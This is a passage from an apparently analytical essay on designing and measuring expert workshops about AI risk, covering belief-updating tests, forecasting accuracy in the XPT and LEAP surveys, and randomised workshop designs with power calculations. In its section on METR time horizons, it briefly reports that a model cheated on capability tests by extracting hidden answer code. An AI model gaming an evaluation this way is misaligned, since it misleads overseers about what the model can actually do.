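The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hemming describes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, collects experts' estimates before and after discussion. The organisers recruit a varied group of experts, who investigate the problem separately and give a private first estimate. The experts then see how their estimates compare with the group's, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and give a second anonymous estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. If the answers will soon be known, the organisers can score both sets of estimates to see whether discussion helped.

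The main danger is that discussion makes people's errors more alike. When experts err independently, their mistakes partly cancel out in the average. When they share the same mistakes, averaging helps less. If n experts each have a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

The table uses invented numbers for eight experts who don't lean the same way to begin with.

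| | Typical individual error | Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 20 points | 0.1 | 9.2 points |
| After a moderately helpful discussion | 16 points | 0.3 | 10.0 points |
| After a very helpful discussion | 14 points | 0.3 | 8.7 points |

In the middle row, the typical expert became more accurate, but the group's average became less accurate. An organiser who scored only individuals would call the meeting a success, but a policymaker who relied on the group's average would have been better off using the one from before the meeting.

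The gains from discussion seem to outweigh the losses, at least for forecasts of world events. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that experts estimating geopolitical outcomes lost relatively little independence through discussion, and that better group accuracy made up for that loss. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, likewise found that the protocol performed well compared with a simple average and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. That comparison covers the whole protocol, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from discussion.

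These results are encouraging for AI meetings, but geopolitical forecasters learn within months whether they were right. Without such quick feedback, participants discussing the year 2100 may find it harder to tell good arguments from confidently stated ones.

### Predicting one's own change of mind

Organisers can also look for signs of irrational updating without knowing the correct answers. As with cruxes, a coherent person's possible later estimates should average out to her present one, so organisers can ask participants before the meeting what they expect to believe after it and check whether that matches their current estimates.

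Suppose a participant puts the risk at 10%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she will still say 10% after the meeting, a 40% chance that she will say 20%, and a 10% chance that she will say 5%. Her average expected answer is:

0.5 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 13.5%

If she expects good arguments to cause this rise, she should raise her estimate to 13.5% before the meeting. But she may expect something else to move her, such as a persuasive crowd. People can coherently predict that they will give in to pressure, so organisers should ask her why she expects to change. They could also ask separately what she expects to say in public and to write in private.

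Asking only "Do you expect your estimate to go up or down?" would not work. In the previous section, the estimate of the concerned participant with a crux had an 80% chance of rising from 25% to 29.7% and a 20% chance of falling to 6.2%. She could coherently say that her estimate would probably go up, because the less likely fall would be much larger.

A large shift at one meeting doesn't show that participants were incoherent, since the arguments may have surprised them. Shifts in the same direction over many meetings are stronger evidence of incoherence. If an organiser's events raise estimates by an average of six points year after year, new participants who know this should start about six points higher. If they don't, they are either ignoring a predictable effect or expecting to be swayed by something other than evidence.

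### How much movement is too much?

Another test compares how much people change their minds with how much surer they become. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) defines movement as the sum of squared changes in a person's probability p. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

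Take someone who will see two fair coins tossed, one after the other, and wants to know whether both will land heads.

| Coins | Her probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so her average movement is 0.1875. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and always ends at zero.

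The rule holds for any kind of evidence. When a person moves from probability p to probability q, a little algebra gives:

movement − reduction = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

Since a rational person's q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose a participant starts a meeting at 25%, rises to 40% after an alarming talk, and returns to 25% after a reassuring one. Her movement is 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.045. Her uncertainty is 0.1875 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is zero even though she changed her mind twice.

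This doesn't make her irrational, because good evidence sometimes cancels out. The rise to 40% put her movement 0.075 above her reduction in uncertainty, and the return to 25% narrowed that gap by 0.03. If the opening talk had been reassuring and she had fallen to 10% instead, her movement would have been 0.075 below her reduction. The difference for one person on one question therefore depends on which way the evidence happened to go. Across many people and questions, the differences should average out to about zero, and if they don't, people are probably overreacting or underreacting to evidence.

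One person's beliefs have to move a lot before the movement counts as evidence by itself. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, total movement should exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Reaching 2.07 would take about eight swings between 25% and 75%.

The averaged test has been applied to 3,408 forecasters who gave nearly 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of the year tended to show the same excess in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who forecast most often.

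*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. If the same is true of beliefs about AI risk, a workshop full of suggestive arguments could change participants' beliefs too much, and a major breakthrough could change them too little.

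The test has serious limitations for a small meeting. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A change of ten percentage points has a movement of 0.01, so an organiser would need 300 such changes. If each change were from 0.10% to 0.12%, like that in the sceptics' median in 2023, the organiser would need 75 million. Participants who hear the same speakers also don't provide independent tests, since one unusually good talk could move them all in the same direction.

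Random variation in people's answers also adds movement. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and a reliability of 0.9, this variation adds about 0.0125 to each person's movement between two surveys, as much as a real change of 11 points would. With only two surveys, the formula shows only whether people moved towards 50%, and it always gives zero for anyone who started at 50%.

Most importantly, a person can pass the test while being badly wrong. Someone who ignores all the evidence passes because her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are both zero. Most of the people who hardly changed their minds in the XPT would pass too, whether they had weighed their opponents' arguments or dismissed them.

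### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored participants' 2022 forecasts on them and published the main findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

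Their forecasts about AI were much less accurate. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
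| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. This difference matters a good deal for judging AI forecasts, but it doesn't show in overall accuracy, which was about equal for the two groups.

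Other forecasters have made similar mistakes about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

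The typical XPT participant also failed to beat two simple formulas. One predicted no change and the other extended the current trend. Both were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

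These scores compare groups, so they don't show whether four months of debate made anyone more accurate. Since participants made forecasts at several stages, researchers could compare their first and last answers to the 38 questions. If the last answers were closer to what happened, the debate would have been useful even though it didn't bring the two sides together.

### LEAP's forecasts of AI time horizons

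LEAP offers a faster check. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked its panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model by the end of the year. METR measures these time horizons, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with an 80% time horizon of three hours should succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

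On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months to go. Some panelists may have seen the result before they answered, and the forecasts could have been lower if they hadn't.

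The medians now look much too low. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% time horizon has grown at that rate since May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the experts' median forecast. It would have passed eight hours in October 2026, whereas the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028.

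This is an extrapolation, and the measurements are less precise than they look. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR tested it in June, for instance by extracting hidden code containing the answer. METR (2026) put the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at over 270 hours if it counted as success. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. But plausible errors in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

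A forecast can also look better or worse as the measurements change. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. In November, METR reported up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, close to Cotra's original forecast. Organisers who want to score participants on such questions should specify in advance which tasks will be used and how cheating will be treated.

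### Does near-term accuracy carry over to 2100?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to decide how much weight to give their longer-range forecasts. This seems sensible, but the XPT provides little support for it so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

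That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 38 questions covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI, and someone who understands AI may know little about the price of hydrogen. A score based on so few questions also depends partly on luck, which would hide a modest relationship.

The AI questions alone do favour the experts, who gave the four outcomes in the table between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' probabilities. But the four outcomes are not independent, because they all largely reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. The evidence for the experts' view of AI progress is therefore probably much closer to a single ratio of two to four than to the odds of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the four ratios.

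Suppose a reader trusted the two groups equally and averaged their median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 (3% for the experts and 0.38% for the other group) to get 1.7%. If she now trusts the experts three times as much as the other group, her estimate rises to 2.3%. Trusting them 65 times as much would raise it only to just under 3%.

She should probably move less than that, because a forecaster could correctly predict AI's progress on every benchmark and still be wrong about the danger, which also depends on whether people can control the systems. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected similar capabilities from AI by 2100 but disagreed greatly about how dangerous it would be.

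Near-term accuracy is more useful for judging estimates that depend on rapid progress. If a sceptic's estimate is low mainly because they expect AI to advance slowly, the results so far are a good reason to raise it. The results are hardly relevant if the estimate is low because the sceptic thinks killing everyone is extremely hard. The XPT's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

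## How would one design a meeting whose effect can be measured?

An organiser can find out within months whether a meeting changed participants' estimates for 2100, although nobody will know for decades whether those estimates were right. Suppose she is running a two-day workshop on loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will do serious harm and nobody will be able to stop them. She has accepted 80 experts, some worried and some sceptical, and has room for 40 at a time. She draws lots to decide who attends in March and who goes on a wait-list, serving as the control group until an identical session in July.

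### The timetable

The main question could be the one suggested earlier, whether AI systems beyond their operators' control will kill at least 100 million people in a single year before 2050. The organiser tests it on a few worried experts and a few sceptics who aren't among the 80, and revises it until they all interpret it the same way.

She should finish this before the discussion starts, because groups can settle on different meanings. In *Links Between Behavior Change Techniques and Mechanisms of Action*, Connell, Carey and colleagues (2018) had 105 experts rate how various techniques change people's behaviour, discuss their ratings in five separate groups, and rate again. All five groups rated two of the techniques. Afterwards they differed mainly on the vaguer one, "social support (unspecified)", apparently because some groups had agreed on what it meant and others hadn't. The ratings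 from before and after the discussions are also hard to compare, because the researchers changed the question and the answer options in between, after experts complained about them.

| When | What happens | Who answers | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before | The organiser settles the definitions and sends them to everyone | – | Prevents changes of meaning |
| Four weeks before | First private estimate, then the lottery | All 80 | The starting point |
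| Day 1, early morning | Attendees read the briefing, then give a second private estimate | All 80 | Reading |
| Day 1, late morning, to day 2, noon | Attendees discuss in small groups, then give a third private estimate | All 80 | Discussion |
| Day 2, afternoon | Public vote | The 40 attendees | Being seen |
| Day 2, before anyone leaves | Final private ballot | All 80 | What remains after the vote |
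| Three months later | Follow-up by email | All 80 | What lasts |

Participants give their first estimate before the lottery, so nobody's starting answer depends on knowing which session they will attend. The control group doesn't get the briefing until July, but fills in every private form on the same day as the attendees, so that any effect of answering the questions is the same in both groups. Behavioural scientists introduced control groups about a century ago because testing people beforehand affected the results, according to *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*

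The third estimate also serves as the first ballot in the private-ballot test, so it should include whatever question the participants will vote on.

Here are some invented results. The percentages come from each group's average log-odds.

| Private answer | Attendees | Controls | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| After reading | 11.9% | 10.4% | 0.15 |
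| After discussion | 18.2% | 10.4% | 0.65 |
| Final ballot | 19.0% | 10.4% | 0.70 |
| Three months later | 14.2% | 11.9% | 0.20 |

Reading accounted for 0.15 of the shift, discussion for 0.50 and the public vote for 0.05. Three months later, the attendees were still 0.40 above their starting point, but the control group had risen by 0.20 without attending. The lasting effect was therefore 0.20, less than a third of the original shift. Without the control group, the organiser would have thought it was twice as large.

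The 0.50 for discussion may include some changes that would have happened without it, since people who have just read a briefing might keep revising their views on their own. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, examined this by comparing group discussion of immigration reform with individual reflection and with information alone, among several hundred constituents of two US senators. The workshop's organiser could send the briefing to a random half of the controls and ask them to think it over for two days, but each half would have only 20 people.

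### Who sits where

The organiser seats the 40 attendees at eight tables of five. She sorts them by first estimate into five bands of eight people, then randomly assigns one person from each band to each table. Every table then has a similar range of views, and nobody can choose to sit with friends.

Organisers can randomly assign people to discussion groups even at a large event. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) reports an experiment in which 2,793 people discussed the federal budget at 339 tables in 19 American cities on the same day. The organisers shuffled cards with table numbers and handed them out as people arrived. Participants couldn't switch tables, and the tables were round, which helped keep conversation within each group. People tended to move towards the views of those they sat with, and the researchers found no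 sign of like-minded tables becoming more extreme.

With random seating alone, the organiser can measure only how the mix of people at a table affects its members. The effect of discussion can't be measured this way, because everyone in the experiment had a discussion. To measure the effect of the workshop itself, the organiser needs the controls.

Giving every table a similar mix of people means the meeting can't be used to study the effects of that mix, but eight tables would have revealed little about them anyway. *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?* reports only sporadic effects of composition across three experiments with 330 randomly composed groups of about ten people.

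The organiser may also want to know which arguments changed people's minds. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups. When members expressed more support for a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move further towards it, especially if they justified their support well. Whether their points were new made no comparable difference. But nobody assigns arguments at random, and a group that was already coming to favour a proposal may have produced better arguments for it as a result. Transcripts can therefore suggest which arguments changed people's minds, but an organiser can't confirm this from transcripts alone.

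### How large a shift can 40 people reveal?

Changes in belief vary from person to person, so a small group can show an average shift by chance. If these changes averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, about two thirds of people who began at 10% would end up between 4% and 23%.

By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. This requires a true shift of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the 80%). With 40 people answering before and after:

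smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × 1/√40 ≈ 0.44

That would take the typical participant from 10% to about 15%. An exact calculation for a sample this small gives 0.45.

Adding a control group makes the estimate more trustworthy but less precise, because the controls' average also varies by chance:

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.63

Influence within tables reduces precision further. It multiplies the variance of the attendees' average by the factor used earlier for group polarization, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the table size and r is the correlation between changes at the same table. The controls haven't met, so their variance doesn't grow. Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, give the formula for this situation. When individual changes vary equally in both groups, it becomes:

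smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × √([1 + (m − 1)r]/40 + 1/40)

Connell and colleagues' study offers a rough guide to r. Before the discussions, the correlation between ratings from the same group was at most 0.10. Afterwards, it reached 0.26 for one item but stayed low for most. These figures are for ratings rather than changes in ratings, and the groups had 21 members, but 0.2 seems a reasonably cautious guess for r.

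| Design | Smallest detectable shift | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 attendees, no controls, independent answers | 0.44 | 15% |
| 40 attendees and 40 controls, independent answers | 0.63 | 17% |
| The same, eight tables of five, r = 0.1 | 0.69 | 18% |
| The same, eight tables of five, r = 0.2 | 0.74 | 19% |
| The same, four tables of ten, r = 0.2 | 0.86 | 21% |

To detect a shift of 0.44, the organiser would need 40 people without controls, 160 with controls, and 224 with controls and tables of five if r = 0.2. These figures are a little too low, because eight tables are too few to measure r well.

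Ignoring the tables typically makes standard errors and p-values too small, according to *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials*. If the workshop produced a shift of 0.45, an organiser who treated everyone as independent would divide it by a standard error of 0.224 and get 2.0, just above the 1.96 needed for significance. The correct standard error is 0.265, which gives 1.7.

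Small tables help, but each needs a moderator. Candel and van Breukelen calculate the most economical table size as:

m = √((c/s) × (1 − r)/r)

Here c is the cost of adding a table and s is the cost of adding a participant. At r = 0.2, tables of five are best if a table costs about six times as much as a participant. If experts' flights and hotels make the two costs equal, the best table size is two, which is too small for a group discussion, so five is a compromise.

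Adding controls is a cheaper way to gain precision, since controls only fill in forms. Using 120 controls instead of 40 lowers the threshold from 0.74 to 0.65, but the organiser would have to tell applicants that most of them might not get a place.

A single workshop would still probably miss an effect of the size that earlier studies found. The Harvard audience's mean rose by the equivalent of about 0.26 in log-odds. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median changed by 0.18 among sceptics and 0.29 among concerned participants. If the workshop's true effect were 0.26, the organiser would have about a one-in-six chance of a significant result.

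A significant result might also mislead her. An estimate has to reach 0.52 to be significant here, so any significant result would be at least double the true effect. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in studies of medical training, where the median sample is 25 and fewer than 1% of studies have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. They advise treating published effects as upper bounds.

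### Pooling several meetings

Combining the results of several meetings gives a more precise estimate than any one of them. Suppose three organisers run the same design and find shifts of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 in log-odds, each with a standard error of 0.265. Only the first is statistically significant on its own. The average shift is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.265/√3 = 0.153, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8. From a starting probability of 10%, that is a rise to between 12% and 20%.

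This calculation assumes that the meetings had the same true effect and differed only by chance. In practice, one might have better speakers or more stubborn participants. If true effects vary between meetings with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the average over k meetings is:

√((τ² + 0.265²)/k)

The table shows how many meetings, each with 40 attendees and 40 controls, would give an 80% chance of detecting the average effect.

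| Average effect | If every meeting has the same effect | If effects vary (τ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.26 | 9 | 19 |

Nineteen workshops are a lot for one organiser, but a field that holds many meetings a year could reach that number by pooling results. Pooling works only if every meeting uses the same question, scale and timing, and every organiser publishes her result whatever it is. An average of only the impressive results would be too high.

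Naqvi and colleagues suggest that researchers who expect others to pool their results should plan for precision rather than statistical significance. The organiser says in advance that she will estimate the effect to within about 0.5 either way, instead of asking whether 40 people are enough to detect it. An estimate to within 0.2 would take about 193 people in each group, even if their answers were independent. On this view, a small workshop's result is a useful contribution even if it is inconclusive.

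### Linking answers without exposing people

The organiser has to link each person's five private answers, but participants may be less candid if she knows whose they are. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a suicide-prevention study in the US military, cites evidence that people under-report suicidal thoughts when researchers can identify them. An expert whose estimate would embarrass her employer has a similar but weaker reason to withhold it.

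A common way to link each participant's responses is to have participants create a code from facts that only they know. *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings*, a study of festivals such as Burning Man, asked for the first three letters of the first road people had lived on, the day of the month they were born and the last two letters of their mother's maiden name. It accepted codes that were at least 80% similar, to allow for typing errors, then checked that age and gender matched.

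These codes often fail to link records correctly. *CANDIDATE*, which presents a tool for generating them, cites a study of 745 people in which the codes linked 75.2% of records correctly, left 22.1% unmatched and linked 2.7% to the wrong person. The Airman's Edge researchers cite match rates as high as 92.7%, and *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program on Social-Emotional Competence* notes that the codes work better in small groups, though there is no accepted best practice.

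At the lower success rate, the organiser would lose about 18 of her 80 participants and mismatch two more. If she linked the first answer of someone at 1% to the last answer of someone at 50%, she would record a change of 4.6 in log-odds. That error alone would raise the average change among 40 people by 0.11. Famous experts would also be easier to identify, because anyone could look up their birthdays.

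Printed codes avoid these errors, but some people lose them. *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* reports that 28 of 291 participants in a field experiment in Sierra Leone had lost their code cards after six months.

For 80 experts with email addresses, it is simpler to have someone outside the project hold the key that links participants to their codes. *Reflections on the Development and Implementation of a University Student Health* describes a survey in which students created their own codes and a statistician, acting as data custodian, replaced these with new ones. The custodian kept the key in a file that the researchers couldn't open. For the workshop, a custodian at a university could send each participant a personal link to every form and give the organiser only the new codes and the answers.

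This makes the answers confidential rather than anonymous, and the invitation should say so. It should also set out a few rules:

- The custodian never tells the organiser, the funder or an employer who gave an answer.
- The organiser publishes no average for fewer than five people.
- The public data leave out employers and job titles, since a table of five may have only one civil servant.
- The custodian deletes the key once the three-month answers are in.

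### Fixing the analysis in advance

The organiser could choose to report the mean or the median, the estimate after discussion or at three months, and results for everyone or only the sceptics. If she tested ten independent outcomes at the 5% level and the workshop had no effect, she would have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

She can prevent this by publishing a dated plan before she sees any answers beyond the first estimates. In it, she names one main outcome, such as the change in log-odds from the first estimate to the final private ballot, attendees minus controls. She also states how she will treat answers of 0% and account for participants being grouped at tables. Finally, she commits to analysing people in the groups the lottery put them in, so someone who cancels the day before the workshop still counts as an attendee.

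The plan should also include secondary outcomes, such as the three-month difference, the spread of estimates, and how much people changed places in the order from least to most worried. Controls are essential for the last two, since answering twice can narrow the spread even without a meeting. In two large deliberative polls, Goyal and colleagues found that participants changed places more than controls did on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other.

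The plan should also deal with missing answers. In the budget experiment, 22% of people who completed the first survey didn't complete the second, and Esterling and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates that took account of people's first answers and the views at their table. The workshop's organiser could do the same, then check whether her conclusion would still hold if everyone who dropped out had kept their first estimate.

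### What to report

Medical researchers have a reporting guideline for meetings and panels that seek consensus. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* describes how they developed it, starting from 56 possible checklist items and using a Delphi panel. Its summary reports that 72 people joined the panel and that 58, 54 and 51 completed the three rounds, figures that reports of AI meetings often omit. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* adds that the checklist suits any consensus method and may be useful in the social sciences.

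A report on the workshop would need some further items, because it makes a claim about changed beliefs as well as agreement:

- how many people the organiser invited, how many accepted, and how she chose them
- who paid for the meeting, wrote the briefing and picked the speakers
- the exact questions and definitions, with any changes
- how she assigned people to sessions and tables
- how many people in each group answered each form, and on what date
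- the mean, median and spread for each group at each stage, in percentages and log-odds
- how many people moved up, moved down and stayed put
- the public vote next to the private ballots
- what counted as consensus, and when she decided on that definition
- the correlation within tables and the confidence interval for the main result
- the analysis plan and every departure from it

Most of this fits on two pages. The correlation within tables is especially valuable to other organisers, who otherwise have to guess it when planning their own meetings.

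### Cheaper versions

An organiser with one day and no wait-list can split the participants in half and use each half as a control for the other. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, did this with 133 residents of the New Haven area in 2002. Half the groups first discussed whether towns should share tax revenue, and the other half discussed the local airport. Everyone answered questions on both subjects, then the groups swapped topics.

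On a scale from −1 to 1, people who had just discussed revenue-sharing moved 0.31 towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and away from local control. Those who had discussed the airport instead hardly moved on revenue-sharing (−0.01), but they moved by 0.32 once they had discussed it too.

Discussion changed views on the airport less than views on revenue-sharing. People who had discussed the airport moved by 0.17 and the others by 0.09, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that residents had already heard the arguments, since the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue-sharing only seven times. Loss of control over AI is probably more like the airport, in that experts will already have heard the arguments.

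At a one-day workshop, four of the eight tables could discuss loss of control in the morning while the other four discuss AI-assisted bioweapons. Everyone gives private estimates for both at lunch, and the tables swap subjects in the afternoon. This compares only 20 people with 20 others, so the smallest detectable shift is about 1.2 in log-odds, for example from 10% to 27%. The two subjects also overlap, so if the bioweapons tables spend an hour on how fast AI is improving, their estimates for loss of control may rise too, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

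An online panel avoids travel, and with prepared feedback like that of Bolger and colleagues, it also avoids the need for discussion tables. A random half of the panel sees arguments from earlier participants, while the other half answers twice without seeing any. With 200 people, the smallest detectable shift is 0.40. Naqvi and colleagues give typical Delphi panel sizes of 10 to 30 experts from one discipline and 30 to 90 from several, but these ranges are meant to ensure a good mix of expertise, so they don't help in calculating how many people are needed to detect a change.

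The easiest option is the one Kestin and Soares used at Harvard, where the audience scanned a code and answered four questions before the event and five after it.

| Version | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day workshop with wait-list and follow-up | "The workshop raised participants' estimates, and part of the rise lasted three months" | "Experts in general would react this way" |
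| One-day workshop with two subjects | "Discussing this subject changed estimates more than discussing another one" | "The change lasted" |
| Online panel with random feedback | "Reading these arguments changed estimates" | "Meeting in person would have the same effect" |
| Two short surveys, no controls | "Attendees gave higher estimates afterwards" | "The event changed their minds" |

### Will experts put up with it?

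Busy experts will probably fill in five forms, since most of those in a study by Connell and colleagues did much more. The researchers asked each expert to rate at least 338 links between techniques and their effects, join a two-week online discussion under a code name, and then rate the links again. Of the 105 experts, 92 took part in the discussion, writing an average of about 14 comments each, and 100 completed the final ratings.

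That is probably close to the best an organiser can hope for, because the researchers chose volunteers who had passed a screening questionnaire. About 71% of the ACCORD panel completed the last round. At Harvard, where the survey was optional, the matched data covered only about half of the 180 people in the room. If the workshop loses a fifth of each group by the three-month follow-up, the smallest detectable shift rises from 0.74 to about 0.80. To keep 40 people in each group, the organiser would need to start with 50.

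In June, the controls on the wait-list are still due to attend a workshop, so they have more reason to answer than people who have already attended. Paying both groups the same amount for the last form would help reduce this difference.

### Does the measurement spoil the meeting?

Organisers may object that repeated forms interrupt the conversation and make people defend their first answers. Some evidence supports the second objection. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) compared ways of running discussions in Geneva about political rights for foreigners, and found that opinions changed most when participants didn't have to take a position at the start.

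However, those participants also showed no measurable learning, had poor discussions, and were the most strongly influenced by the group. An organiser who skipped the first estimates might therefore see more change, but less of the kind she wants. A confidential form should also commit people to their first estimates less than announcing them to the group would.

An expert workshop has many of the features that make participants more likely to react to being measured. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* lists highly educated participants, people who join because the subject matters to them, repeated measurements and a short follow-up. It gives the Solomon four-group design as one option for studies at risk of such reactions. This workshop would have only 20 people in each of the four groups, which is too few, but several organisers could use the design and pool their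 results.

A single organiser can at least keep the forms short. Three five-minute forms, filled in on site, take 15 minutes out of two days. If she is still concerned, she can drop the form that follows the reading and lose only the ability to separate the effect of the reading from that of the discussion.

### What if the aim is to coordinate?

Many meetings have purposes other than changing beliefs. Laboratories may want to agree on how to report dangerous incidents, or governments may want to know whom to call in an emergency. Participants can achieve either goal without revising any probability estimate, so measuring changes in belief would be the wrong way to test whether these meetings worked.

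The same design also works with questions about actions. After three months, the organiser can ask attendees and controls whether they have shared test results with another laboratory, started a joint project or contacted someone they met through the process. She can check some of the answers against records, which she can't do with beliefs.

She can also test whether the meeting helped people understand one another's intentions. Before and after it, each participant estimates what share of the 80 would support a common reporting rule, and says privately whether they support it. If support stays at 70%, but the attendees' typical guess rises from 40% to 65% while the controls' remains at 40%, the attendees have learned that far more of their colleagues support the rule than they had thought. That could be enough to get a rule adopted, even though nobody has changed their mind about it.
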